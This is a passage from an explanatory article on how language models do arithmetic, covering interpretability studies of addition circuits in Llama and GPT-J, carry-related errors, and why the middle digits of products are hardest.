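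The formula has only 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron and has to fit 10,000 sums, so it couldn't do this well by memorising them. But it describes the neurons' inputs, while the Clock's distinctive claim is about how the neurons combine them. Turning waves in *a* and waves in *b* into a wave in *a* + *b* requires multiplication or an equivalent operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identities above, but they couldn't isolate that step, and they acknowledge that the Pizza shows there are other ways to do it.

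Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models. The helix for the sum affected the answer less there than in GPT-J or Pythia. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?". They found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it also represents the months on a circle of their own, where it could find the answer by moving half a turn from August.

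The addition takes place largely in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons, that write most directly to the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with its group's period as the sum increases, and the vector it adds points along the circle of the same period. The three calendar and clock tasks use subsets of these neurons, plus one extra neuron for hours.

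The researchers then removed either these neurons or all the others in the layer:

| Task | Whole model | Without the 28 neurons | Without the rest of layer 18's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

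The other 31 layers kept working throughout, so the last column doesn't mean that 28 neurons can add on their own. Most of the loss on ordinary sums came from cases where both operands were large, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods.

Activation patching gives the strongest evidence that the tasks share an intermediate sum. When the researchers copied the sum's part of the residual stream from 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. For months, this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly anyway, and for all three tasks it worked at least 40 per cent of the time. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, should make Llama write 14. It wrote the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases and never wrote a month. We would expect the extra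 100 if Llama didn't represent the hundreds digit for such small sums. The researchers had located the relevant part of the stream separately for each task, so they hadn't trained for transfer between tasks.

Their direct test of the circles is less convincing. They used probes trained on ordinary sums to move Llama's position on the circles to that of another number, and on average the answers shifted to match. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. The method also worked well on some questions, such as "seven months after January", and largely failed on others, such as "three months after January". In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for a wider audience, the researchers call their story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The circles evidently carry information that the model can use, but at their normal size they don't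 seem to determine the answer alone.

The 28 neurons may also be the source of the missing multiplication. In Llama's type of MLP, each neuron computes two quantities and multiplies them. In the questions about hours, one neuron's first quantity is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each quantity similarly depends on a different operand. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 respond to a mixture of both operands, so this doesn't yet explain how Llama works out 36 + 59.

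Llama's answers about months also show where its procedure stops being general. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less. Its accuracy fell to 68 per cent for sums in the second cycle and 31 per cent for those in the third, even though a rule for going past December once would also work a second time. Llama had often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. In 63 per cent of the month questions it got wrong, patching its intermediate result into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total.

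### The case for shortcuts

Nikankin and colleagues treat models' periodic features as one part of a wider set of heuristics. The neurons for remainders fit the Clock well, but some others, such as the one that fires only when a number is subtracted from itself, have no obvious role in it.

Nikankin and colleagues' ablations suggest that the wider set matters, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the neurons important for addition in Llama3-8B have different patterns from those in GPT-J. The Clock might therefore be what they call "one method of an ensemble".

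Frequent errors do not rule out an algorithm. GPT-J is often wrong, especially when the operands are large, but a person who knows column addition also makes mistakes, and a model could compute the right positions and then read them badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's errors to the reading stage because they found that its logits tend to decrease as numbers increase, which biases it against large answers. Such errors are compatible with either an imperfectly executed algorithm or a bag of heuristics that gives some sums too little support.

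### One mechanism described twice?

For remainders, the two accounts can be equivalent. A model could have five neurons, one for each possible remainder when a sum is divided by 5. Each neuron fires for its remainder and adds a vector that makes answers with that remainder more likely. Nikankin and colleagues would call these neurons five heuristics. But if the five vectors point in evenly spaced directions, they also form a circle of period 5, and the active neuron marks the sum's position on it.

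Any pattern that depends only on the remainder after dividing by 5 is a constant plus waves of periods 5 and 2.5, which are among the periods Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. So a complete set of remainder rules is also a set of waves.

Feucht and colleagues observed something close to this in Llama. For "four hours after 18:00", no single neuron of period 5 gives the answer. But when each neuron's vector is scaled by its activation, the sum of the vectors points roughly to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. A researcher might see a rule about multiples of 5 in one of these neurons, but would see a rotation in the sum.

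*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the small networks. It argues that the Clock and the Pizza, though they look different, are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows that a few remainders can identify a single number, just as the circles of period 2 and 5 together determine a last digit. On this view, the networks all combine several partial clues that together fit only one number, but they differ in how they obtain each clue. The description also fits a bag of heuristics, where a range serves as another clue.

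The Clock and the bag of heuristics are too easy to reconcile, because enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a finite list of numbers, including that of a neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180. If the Clock were allowed any number of periods, no neuron could count against it. It can be tested only because Kantamneni and Tegmark name four periods and say how the model combines them. A weakness of the bag of heuristics is that researchers can keep adding types of rule until most neurons have a label.

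### Where the predictions differ

The accounts predict different results when someone turns the circles. If a model uses the Clock, moving the first operand one step forward on every circle should raise the answer by 1, whatever the sum. If it uses separate rules, the intervention should work better for some answers than for others, because some are supported by stronger neurons. So far the results have been uneven. Feucht and colleagues had mixed success from one question to the next, and Du and colleagues could change a final 0 to a 2 far more reliably than to a 4. This favours separate rules, although a noisy Clock whose output competes with other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

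Another test is to remove neurons and see which answers change. Without the circle of period 2, the Clock should confuse each number with its neighbours, across all sums. Llama has one neuron in layer 18 for odd sums and another for even ones, and when Feucht and colleagues removed both, probability did move to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. But a bag of rules would do the same if it lost those for odd and even numbers. Removing only the neurons for one remainder, such as 2 after dividing by 5, would be more informative. If the model uses a circle, the positions for 1, 2 and 3 share the same two directions, so accuracy should also fall on sums with a remainder of 1 or 3. If it uses independent rules, those sums should be largely unaffected.

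The clearest evidence that a language model uses the Clock would be a set of neurons that performs the multiplication. Their combined output would match cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) for ordinary sums, and removing them would stop the model from forming the position of *a* + *b*. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this step because it could use many neurons that each recognise a few combinations, like the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

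Longer numbers don't help to decide between the Clock and the bag of heuristics. A Clock whose longest period is 100 gives only the last two digits and needs another source for the rest, and heuristics for results up to 1,000 don't cover a sum of 40,000. Only a procedure that repeats the same step for each column, like the one in Quirke and colleagues' networks, could in principle extend to any length. That procedure also explicitly works out whether a carry will arrive from digits further to the right, which neither the Clock nor the bag does.

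## Why do addition errors fall next to carries?

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to only 3, but 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens. That raises the tens from 9 to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds and makes the answer 402. When a model that writes one digit per token gets the first digit of a sum like this wrong, the digit is usually off by one, as if the model had missed a carry or added one that wasn't there.

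### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models check only the next column to the right. On this account, a model adds the digits in that column but doesn't know what carry will come into it, so it considers both the smallest and the largest possible carry. If both lead to the same result, the model uses it. If they don't, it picks one of the two at random. With two operands, the incoming carry is either 0 or 1:

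| Sum | Tens column | Total with no incoming carry | Total with a carry of 1 | Carry into the hundreds | First digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 4 + 9 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 4, which is right |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 4 + 5 | 9 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4, right half the time |

With two operands, the rule fails only when the next column adds up to 9. The researchers count 19 possible column sums, 18 of them safe, and predict that models will get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time. Their prediction assumes that all 19 sums are equally likely, but 9 is the most common sum of two digits and comes up in 10 of the 100 possible pairs. With random digits, the rule would be right 95 per cent of the time.

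The researchers tested three models, each of which writes one digit per token, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got the first digit right in 92.2 per cent of sums, Mistral 7B in 94.0 per cent and Gemma 2 9B in 98.8 per cent. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy is higher than the rule allows on either calculation.

A second test sorted sums by their carries, with 100 sums of each kind. The models got the first digit right as follows:

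| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| The units carry, but the tens don't | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| The tens carry without help from the units | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| The tens add up to 9 and the units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| The tens add up to 9 and the units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

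The errors occur where the rule predicts, but there are fewer of them than it predicts. A model that ignored the units could not tell the last two kinds of sum apart, so its accuracy on the two should average about 50 per cent however it guessed. The actual averages are about 74, 72 and 87 per cent, so all three models must use some information about the units.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' vectors at the point where the models write the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes read the units digit of the answer correctly less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and did much better on the tens digit. But a model can anticipate a carry without the exact units digit, because a rough estimate of whether the units add up to 10 or more is enough.

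When Gemma 2 9B writes a digit of a sum, it also uses the column to the right. Baeumel and colleagues had found a group of neurons that respond to the tens digits while the model is writing the hundreds digit. In 347 + 231, *The Lookahead Limitation* replaced this group's activations with those from 347 + 482, where 4 + 8 produces a carry. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

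### More numbers, larger carries

Adding more numbers makes the next column less informative, because the carry coming into it can be larger. With four operands, it can be anything from 0 to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so their total with the incoming carry is between 28 and 31, and the carry into the hundreds is either 2 or 3. (It is 3, and the answer is 901.) The rule's accuracy on the first digit therefore falls steadily:

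| Operands | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest carry from one column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Accuracy if all column sums are equally likely | 97% | 93% | 88% | 77% | 66% | 55% |
| Accuracy if all digits are equally likely | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% |

The accuracy of Mistral and the two Gemma models fell along much the same curve, although they did worse than predicted with eight or more operands. A model that looks only one column ahead could exceed this curve by guessing more cleverly, although the researchers describe it as an upper bound. For example, when three numbers are added and their tens digits add up to 9, the units produce a carry 78 per cent of the time, so always assuming a carry would be right more often than guessing at random.

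Llama 3 avoids most of the problem in short sums because it writes three digits at once. Llama 3 8B got every first digit right when the tens added up to 9. But with six-digit numbers, the model has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands, which are part of the first token. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like this. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 79 per cent with no carries to 67 per cent when a carry started in the hundreds and 48 per cent when it started in the tens. That model also got its other digits right only 63 to 79 per cent of the time, so carries were not the only source of error.

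### The carry as a decimal

If models have rough information about several columns, a carry may be a matter of degree inside the network. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe it with a quantity they call the carry potential. To find the carry into the hundreds in 123 + 392 + 136, read the remaining digits of each number as a decimal and add them:

0.23 + 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.51

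The whole part, 1, is the carry. The first digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 + 1, or 6, and the full answer is 651. More generally, if *r*₁ is the column sum one place to the right, *r*₂ the one after that, and so on, the carry potential is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

In the example, the column sums are 14 and 11, which again gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The one-column rule uses only the first term.

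Wen and colleagues suppose that a model has only a noisy estimate of Φ and rounds it down to get the carry:

estimated carry = Φ + ε, rounded down

Here ε is random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The model makes an error when the noise pushes its estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of this is

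*P*(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than *z*. The first term is the risk of losing a carry and the second is the risk of adding one too many. Both are tiny when Φ is halfway between two whole numbers, and one of them approaches 50 per cent when Φ is close to a whole number. A graph of the error rate against Φ therefore has steep sides and a flat bottom between each pair of whole numbers, like a row of bathtubs.

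Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights that uses one token per digit. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one. The off-by-one errors did cluster around whole-number values of Φ. The formula fitted best with σ at about 0.05, where it explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

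With that amount of noise, changing a single digit in the example makes a large difference to the risk for the first digit of the answer:

| Sum | Φ for the hundreds | Distance from a whole number | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 392 + 136 = 651 | 1.51 | 0.49 | Practically zero |
| 163 + 392 + 136 = 691 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 173 + 392 + 136 = 701 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 42% |

In the last sum, an estimate that is only slightly too low gives a carry of 1 instead of 2, and the model writes 6 instead of 7.

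The noise model can also account for the results that were better than the one-column rule predicts. When two numbers have tens that add up to 9, Φ for the hundreds is between 0.90 and 1.08, depending on the units. With σ at 0.05 and random units digits, the formula gives an average accuracy of 69 per cent when the units carry and 76 per cent when they don't. Gemma 2 2B got 68 and 75 per cent. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the value of σ comes from a different model and much longer numbers. Gemma 2 9B did better when the units carried, with 94 per cent against 80 per cent when they didn't. It seems to be biased towards carrying in borderline cases, which noise with a mean of zero can't explain.

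### How far the noise model holds

The same pattern appeared in two other models, with a slightly worse fit (R² of about 0.7). The noise was about 0.05 in Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers and about 0.07 in Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers.

In Qwen3-4B, the noise grew from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a carry potential exactly halfway between two whole numbers has an error rate of almost 5 per cent, so errors can occur in any column. This fits with Levy and Geva's finding that most errors in sums of seven numbers were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes less precise when it combines more numbers, but they didn't test this directly.

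The formula works less well at the two ends of an answer. The last digit has no columns to its right, so its carry potential is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of 50 per cent even though no carry enters that column.

The noise seems avoidable in a transformer. Wen and colleagues also examined the small networks that Quirke and colleagues had trained to add. A partly trained network made errors in the same bathtub pattern, but in a fully trained one, the vectors for different digits formed more clearly separated clusters.

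### Is the right carry still there?

A model that writes the wrong digit may still contain the information for the right one. Wen and colleagues looked for this information in Qwen3-4B's final layer, mostly at the fifth digit of the answer. The vectors there form ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write, and each cluster divides according to the incoming carry. The vectors for wrong answers tend to lie at the edges between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

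In one experiment, the researchers pushed a vector along the line from the average position for a carry of 1 to the average position for a carry of 2. They report four cases, all with column sums ending in 3, so that the right digit was 4 or 5:

| Φ | Right digit | Digit the model wrote | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
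| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong answers were easier to change than the two right ones, as we would expect if they lay close to the boundary. Four cases are too few to establish the general pattern, but the experiment shows that moving in this direction changes the digit.

Probes of the same layer identified the last digit of the column sum with 98.6 per cent accuracy, the incoming carry with 96.8 per cent and the correct digit of the answer with 94.9 per cent. They were less accurate at detecting whether the model's own digit was correct (82.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50). Wen and colleagues attribute this to a gradual change between right and wrong answers as the vector approaches the boundary, with no sharp line separating them.

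They then used two probes to correct Qwen3-4B as it wrote its answers, one to read the column sum and one to estimate the carry potential. If a digit didn't match the column sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential, the program replaced it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. It fixed 30 per cent of the wrong digits and made about 2 per cent of the right ones wrong.

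The margin of 0.1 was important. Without it, the program fixed 44 per cent of the wrong digits but spoiled 6 per cent of the right ones, and only 23.2 per cent of answers were completely correct. The probe's estimate is also noisy, so rounding it strictly causes new errors near whole numbers.

To find out which part of the calculation was weaker, the researchers replaced one probe at a time with the true value, again without the margin:

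| Column sum | Carry | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| From the probe | From the probe | 86.7% |
| True value | From the probe | 90.5% |
| From the probe | True value | 96.0% |

Knowing the true carry helped much more than knowing the true column sum, so the carry is the main bottleneck. But part of the difference may come from the carry probe misreading the model's vectors.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model had computed the correct digit and then failed to write it. The researchers trained the probes on true column sums and carry potentials, so the probes may do some of the calculation themselves. A simpler method, which replaced each digit with a probe's prediction of the correct one, did almost as well on Qwen3-4B (89.1 per cent of digits) and better on Qwen3-8B (95.5 per cent, compared with 94.6).

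### Sums of up to 100 digits

Commercial models also make errors next to carries, according to tests that Bie and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave each model 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and not all of their answers were direct.

The researchers looked for close-carry errors, in which the first wrong digit is either 1 too high next to a column that totals 9 or 1 too low next to a column that totals 10, counting any carry into that column. Columns that total 9 or 10 are the ones where the carry potential is within about 0.1 of 1, so the noise model predicts the most errors there. They make up about a fifth of all columns in random sums.

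In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456, or 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002 per cent of the time.

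Together, the two kinds account for most of every model's errors:

| Model | Errors of either kind |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 answers had only a close-carry error, 8,081 had only a misalignment, and 543 fitted both descriptions.

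Close-carry errors seem to happen largely independently of one another. If a model has the same probability *p* of failing at each close carry, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 2 per cent. A 25-digit sum has about 5 close carries, so the model gets it right 90 per cent of the time. That falls to 74 per cent for 75 digits, with 15 close carries, and to 67 per cent for 100 digits. A model can therefore be very reliable at each step and still get many long sums wrong.

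To test the assumption of independence, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first failure. The counts were often close to what the formula predicts, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than at earlier ones. The noise model implies that *p* should vary between close carries, because some are closer to a whole number than others, but these differences largely average out when the digits are random.

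Misalignment errors have more to do with how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits. At other lengths, the last token holds only one or two digits. Models also tend to misalign numbers by the length of one token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to use three-digit tokens, were most often off by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Single-digit tokens don't prevent misalignment, though, since the models that use them made more of these errors overall.

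### Which errors keep the size right?

A carry error changes a digit by 1, so its effect on the answer's value depends on the digit's position. In a ten-digit answer, an error of 1 in the fifth digit from the left changes the value by at most 0.01 per cent, while the same error in the first digit changes it by at least 10 per cent and can double it.

After writing a wrong digit, models often write later digits that keep the answer close to the correct sum. *The Lookahead Limitation* reports that a model that starts the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 tends to write 391, which is 10 below the correct answer of 401. A model that starts the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 tends to write 400 instead of 398.

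Wen and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-4B added three twelve-digit numbers and wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060. At the first wrong digit, the carry potential was 0.90, and the model carried 1 when it should have carried nothing. That error alone would have made the answer a million too high, but the model then wrote 000 instead of 899, so the answer was only 101,000 too high. An estimate of the answer's overall size could produce this pattern.

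Misalignment usually makes the answer the wrong size, because it affects the leading digits. In the example with 555,555, the shifted sum is more than eight times the right answer. If the model stops after six digits, its answer of 567,900 is still 16 per cent too small. Bie and colleagues found that on sums of 40 to 80 digits, answers with close-carry errors usually differed from the right answer in only a few digits, whereas misaligned answers differed in many.

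### How good are newer models?

Newer models have probably improved on these results, but the available tests measure somewhat different things. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on a set of basic tasks with numbers, including comparisons and fractions as well as addition. In August 2026, he reported these shares of completely correct answers:

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
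|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

On the longer numbers, GPT-5.4 got 65.2 per cent of digits right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.0 per cent, so many of their wrong answers were partly right. Extended reasoning largely removed Gemini 3's difficulty with longer numbers, but it used about 21 times as many tokens and slightly reduced accuracy on shorter numbers.

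Written working also helps smaller models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models additions of 1 to 10 digits in October 2026. Every model solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts, which is a lenient standard. In base 7, where a column carries at 7 instead of 10, the smallest model solved 8 per cent of three-digit additions on the first attempt but 98 per cent within 32.

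An informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, suggests that the newest commercial models have improved further. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers, which no model had managed in May 2025. The test didn't include addition, but its results are a reason to treat Bie and colleagues' error rates as a record of models up to 2025 rather than a limit on what language models can do.

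## Why do the middle digits of a product go wrong?

When a model adds two numbers, each column passes at most a 1 to the next. In multiplication, most columns combine several products of digits, and the carries are much larger. The middle digits of the answer are the hardest to get right because their columns combine the most products and involve the largest carries.

### The columns of 348 × 672

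To work out 348 × 672 on paper, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives nine products. The place values of the two digits determine which column a product belongs to. The 4 and the 7, for example, stand for 40 and 70, so their product is 28 hundreds. You add the products in each column to get the column total, then add the carry from the column to the right to get the running total. You write the last digit of the running total in the answer and carry the rest to the next column.

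| Column | Products | Column total | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×2 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Tens | 4×2 + 8×7 | 64 | 1 | 65 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3×2 + 4×7 + 8×6 | 82 | 6 | 88 | 8 |
| Thousands | 3×7 + 4×6 | 45 | 8 | 53 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 | 18 | 5 | 23 | 3 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 233,856.

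The last digit depends only on 8 × 2. Counting the products that affect carries, the tens digit depends on three products, the hundreds digit on six, the thousands digit on eight and the first two digits on all nine. The first two digits would be the hardest to compute this way, but a model can usually find them by rounding, because the products on the right add little to the size of the answer. 300 × 700 is 210,000, which has the right first digit, and 350 × 670 is 234,500, which has the right first two. Rounding can fail in the uncommon cases where the answer is close to a number at which the first digits change. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489.

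Neither method gives the middle digits. Suppose a model multiplies 348 by 672 using only the first two digits of each number, 34 and 67. The answer could be anything from 340 × 670, which is 227,800, to 349 × 679, which is 236,971. It must start with 22 or 23, but its thousands digit could be any of the ten digits. If the model uses only the last two digits, 48 and 72, their product is 3,456, so the answer must end in 56. The hundreds digit also depends on the missing 3 and 6, and could be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The model needs all six input digits to determine either of the two middle digits.

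Knowing both the rough size of a product and its last digit still leaves many possible answers. For example, 467 numbers lie within 1 per cent of 233,856 and end in 6.

### What a pair of digits reveals

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested leading models of the time on products like this one. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55 per cent. These scores are now out of date, since three commercial models multiplied nine-digit numbers without error in the informal test of June 2026. But the older models got parts of an answer right much more often than the whole answer, and the researchers found a way to predict which parts.

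They calculated how much a few input digits reveal about each output digit. The measure is called relative information gain:

relative information gain = [*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)] / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of an output digit, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the digit is certain and 3.32 if all ten digits are equally likely. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits *X* are known. For two three-digit numbers, the most informative pairs of input digits give these figures:

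| Known input digits | Output digit | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| The last digit of each number | Last | 100% |
| The last digit of each number | Second to last | 10.1% |
| The first digit of each number | Second | 8.8% |
| The first digit of each number | First | 79.2% |
| Any pair | Third or fourth | 1% at most |

In 348 × 672, knowing the 3 and the 6 narrows the first digit of the answer to 1 or 2, and about 89 per cent of products of three-digit numbers with those leading digits start with 2. Knowing the 3 and the 6 barely helps to predict the third digit.

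These figures describe multiplication itself, so they would be the same for any model. A model that learns from examples should therefore pick up the first and last digits easily, because a rule about two input digits covers most cases. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had all learned such patterns.

Training on more examples didn't solve the problem. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million products, was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. GPT2-XL was trained from random weights on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits, nearly all that exist. It still failed on products of three-digit numbers, even with one token for each digit.

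### Accuracy at each position

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits, and measured accuracy on each digit of the answer. They put a space between digits so that each became a separate token, and trained the models to write the answer directly. Both models got the first and last digits right more than 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

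A graph of accuracy against digit position is therefore U-shaped. The dip in the middle was deeper for five-digit numbers than for three-digit ones, and it appeared at every training set size tested, from 6,480 to 64,800 examples. If errors simply built up as carries moved from right to left, accuracy would be lowest at the first digit instead of in the middle.

Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the simplest rule for each output digit works. They define a subgroup as a set of input digits paired with one output digit. To measure its quality, they replace the other input digits with zeros, multiply, and check how often the result has the right digit in that position. A quality of 1 means the rule always works.

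For example, 47 × 56 is 2,632. If we keep only the 7 and the 6, the product is 42. The last digit is always right, because the missing tens digits can only add multiples of 10, so the quality of this subgroup for the last digit is 1. But 42 has a 4 in the tens place where the answer has a 3, because we left out 4 × 6 and 7 × 5.

We can work out the quality for the tens digit exactly, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. The tens digit of the small product is right only when the two missing products add up to a multiple of 10, which happens in 1,010 of the pairs. Keeping other digits helps surprisingly little:

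| Input digits kept | Quality for the tens digit |
|---|---|
| The last digit of each number | 12.5% |
| The first digit of one number and the last digit of the other | 16.9% |
| Three of the four digits, at best | 18.9% |
| All four digits | 100% |

A model that starts with simple rules gets almost no reward for a partial improvement, because it could use three of the four digits and still be wrong four times out of five.

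These figures follow the worked examples in Deng and colleagues' paper, which compare single digits. The paper's formula compares whole numbers, so 42 would not match a final digit of 2 and even the perfect rule would fail. The measure also understates how well the factors' first digits predict the product's first digit, because replacing the other digits with zeros always rounds down. In the paper's example of 93 × 47, the rule gives 90 × 40, or 3,600, but the answer is 4,371. A model could do better by learning which first digit is most common when the factors start with 9 and 4. Relative information gain allows for this, so it is a better guide to the left-hand end of the U.

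The digits at the ends are also easier to guess. For products of two-digit numbers, Deng and colleagues calculate an entropy of 2.90 bits for the first digit and 3.03 for the last, compared with 3.32 for each of the two middle digits. The last digit is 0 in 27 per cent of products, whereas the values of the middle digits are spread almost evenly.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models don't learn the algorithm for multiplication. In their view, a model first learns rules that use few digits and moves on to more complicated ones only when the simpler rules no longer reduce its errors. They also checked whether the models used the partial products of written multiplication, such as 4 × 56 and 7 × 56. Fine-tuning on multiplication made both models better at these smaller calculations, but fine-tuning on the smaller calculations beforehand made them slightly worse at the full multiplication.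 Partial products from three other methods gave the same results.

This is some evidence that the models had not been combining partial products, but it isn't conclusive. A model can learn 4 × 56 without learning what to do with the result, and training on one narrow task can damage its performance on another. The U-shape is also weak evidence for shortcuts. A model gradually learning the whole column method would probably master the first and last digits before the middle ones too, because they need fewer steps.

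### Models that miss the last digit

The last digit is easy to calculate, but models without special training often get it wrong. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral without fine-tuning. Their prompt contained two correct multiplications, followed by the one to solve.

One test problem was 592 × 392, which is 232,064. The versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights both gave a high probability to the correct first digit, 2. But they wrote the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20 per cent of attempts, although it follows directly from 2 × 2. When the prompt included the first five digits of the answer, the smaller model got the last digit right twice as often, and the larger one more than three times as often.

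The attempts differed because the researchers used a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They ran each model 100 times on the same prompt, switching off a random 10 per cent of its internal units each time. The confidence in a digit is the share of runs that produced it, so it is not the probability that the model itself gives to the token. The averages over ten problems of each size were:

| Model | Digits in each number | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, given all the earlier ones |
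|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

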